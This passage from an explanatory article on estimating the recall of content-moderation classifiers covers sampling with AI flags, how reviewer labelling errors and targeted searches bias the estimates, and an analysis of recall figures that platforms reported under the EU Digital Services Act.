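Gemini's flags are much more useful for forming groups. Splitting each of the three score groups by whether Gemini flagged the message gives six groups. With 3,000 human labels allocated optimally among them, the standard error falls from 177 to about 120. Achieving the same precision without the flags would take more than twice as many labels. As before, this assumes that Gemini detects misses equally well at every score.

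Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content, and that its next reports will reflect this. To judge those figures, readers would need to know how many items people also labelled and how Meta corrected for disagreements between the people and the AI.

### How labelling mistakes distort recall

All the calculations so far assume that the human labels are right. If reviewers wrongly call 1 harmless message in 1,000 harmful, they would mislabel about 998 unflagged messages, compared with 300 real misses. Among the 700 harmless flagged messages, they would make fewer than one such mistake on average. Estimated recall would be about 701 / (701 + 1,298), or 35%, half the true value. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would contain the same proportion of mistakes.

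If the investigator knows the reviewers' error rate, subtracting it from the apparent elusion gives roughly the right answer (0.13% − 0.10% = 0.03%). But the estimate is very sensitive to small errors in that rate. An investigator who believed the rate was 0.12% would estimate 100 misses and a recall of 88%. Measuring an error rate of 0.1% to within 20% would take about 96,000 messages already known to be harmless.

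Rechecking every message that a reviewer calls harmful is much easier. In a random sample of 3,000 unflagged messages, a reviewer would call about four harmful, and three of those calls would usually be mistakes. More careful readers can decide these cases in minutes, using the adjudication methods described earlier.

That check doesn't find harmful messages that reviewers wrongly called harmless. If reviewers overlook 10% of the harm in both groups, estimated recall is still 630 / (630 + 270), or 70%. But the harm a classifier misses is often subtler than the harm it flags. If reviewers overlook 5% of the harm among flagged messages and 30% among unflagged ones, estimated recall rises to 76%. To measure how much harm reviewers overlook, the investigator can have someone reread a sample of the messages they called harmless, drawing more heavily from the high-scoring ones and weighting the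 results to correct for this.

### Why targeted searches need separate treatment

Reading 3,000 messages from the highest-scoring unflagged group would find about 60 misses. This count alone doesn't give a valid estimate of recall, because the investigator chose messages that were likely to be misses and left most of the collection unread. It would be wrong to treat these messages as a random sample of all the unflagged messages, which would imply nearly 20,000 misses and a recall of 3%, or to assume the 60 were the only misses, which would give a recall of 92%.

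An investigator can still use the misses found by a search in an estimate if they are kept separate from the random sample. In the earlier comparison, the most productive search found 176 misses in 3,000 messages. The investigator can add those 176 to an estimate of the misses among the other 995,600 unflagged messages, based on a new random sample of them. This is stratified sampling with one group read in full. If the new sample has 3,000 messages, the standard error of the total would be about 203, all of it from the messages that the search didn't cover.

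Another tempting shortcut is to compare two searches. If they find different misses by chance, the overlap between them gives an estimate of the total:

estimated total = found by search A × found by search B / found by both

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many appear in a second catch. Suppose one search finds 60 misses, another finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. The two searches found 80 different misses, so 20 would seem to remain.

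In fact there are 300 misses, so 220 have not been found. The estimate would be this wrong if 100 of the misses were easy to find and neither search could find the other 200. If one search found 60% of the easy misses and the other independently found 50%, both would find the same 30. The calculation would then correctly estimate the number of easy misses but leave out the other 200.

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, which Webber calls unrealistic for document searches. The estimate is too low when both searches favour the same easy cases, because they overlap too much, and too high when they favour different cases. The 80 distinct misses prove that recall is at most 700 / 780, or about 90%, but not how much lower it is.

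### What platforms report under the Digital Services Act

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* settles part of the question that Wei and colleagues raised about the word "accuracy". An early draft of its reporting template included only an accuracy rate and an error rate. The final version requires accuracy, precision and recall on separate rows for each type of moderation system. The largest platforms must also break these figures down by official EU language.

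Companies must describe how they calculated the figures. Other indicators they may discuss include elusion, which the regulation lists as "false omission rate". The regulation also calls for a measure of users' exposure to illegal or prohibited content, such as its share of all views. This measure doesn't convert directly into recall, because one missed post may have a million views and another none.

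The regulation requires recall figures "for automatically removed content", which is seriously ambiguous because removed content alone can't show what a system missed. The instructions don't specify which items to test, how many to label or how to report uncertainty. A company could test all visible posts or only those that users reported, and the results could be very different.

The first reports on the new templates cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for eight platforms. Six are shown here. The last column doesn't come from the reports. It is the share of violating items that a test set must have contained if all three figures came from the same set:

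share violating = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of test items that violate the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
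| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

X and TikTok report far higher recall than Facebook, but their figures imply test sets made up mostly of violating items. Most ordinary posts don't violate the rules, so these companies may have tested mainly content that their systems or users had already identified. If so, we can learn little from the figures about harm that nobody noticed. Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all describe the same set of items, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% would require an accuracy of at least 88%, which is higher than Snapchat reports. The figures may be averages over different systems or countries.

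YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its system missed more than 99.8% of violating items, despite an accuracy of 98.9%. For ads, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96%. A gap this large seems at least as likely to reflect different definitions or methods as a difference in performance.

The language figures are incomplete too. Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X reported them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave none by language or country. An overall average could therefore hide poor recall in a less common language.

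The figures that companies publish voluntarily need the same care. Under the heading of "enforcement precision", Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. This isn't precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. The classifier in the example would also score below 0.1% on Meta's measure, although half of the messages it flags are harmless.
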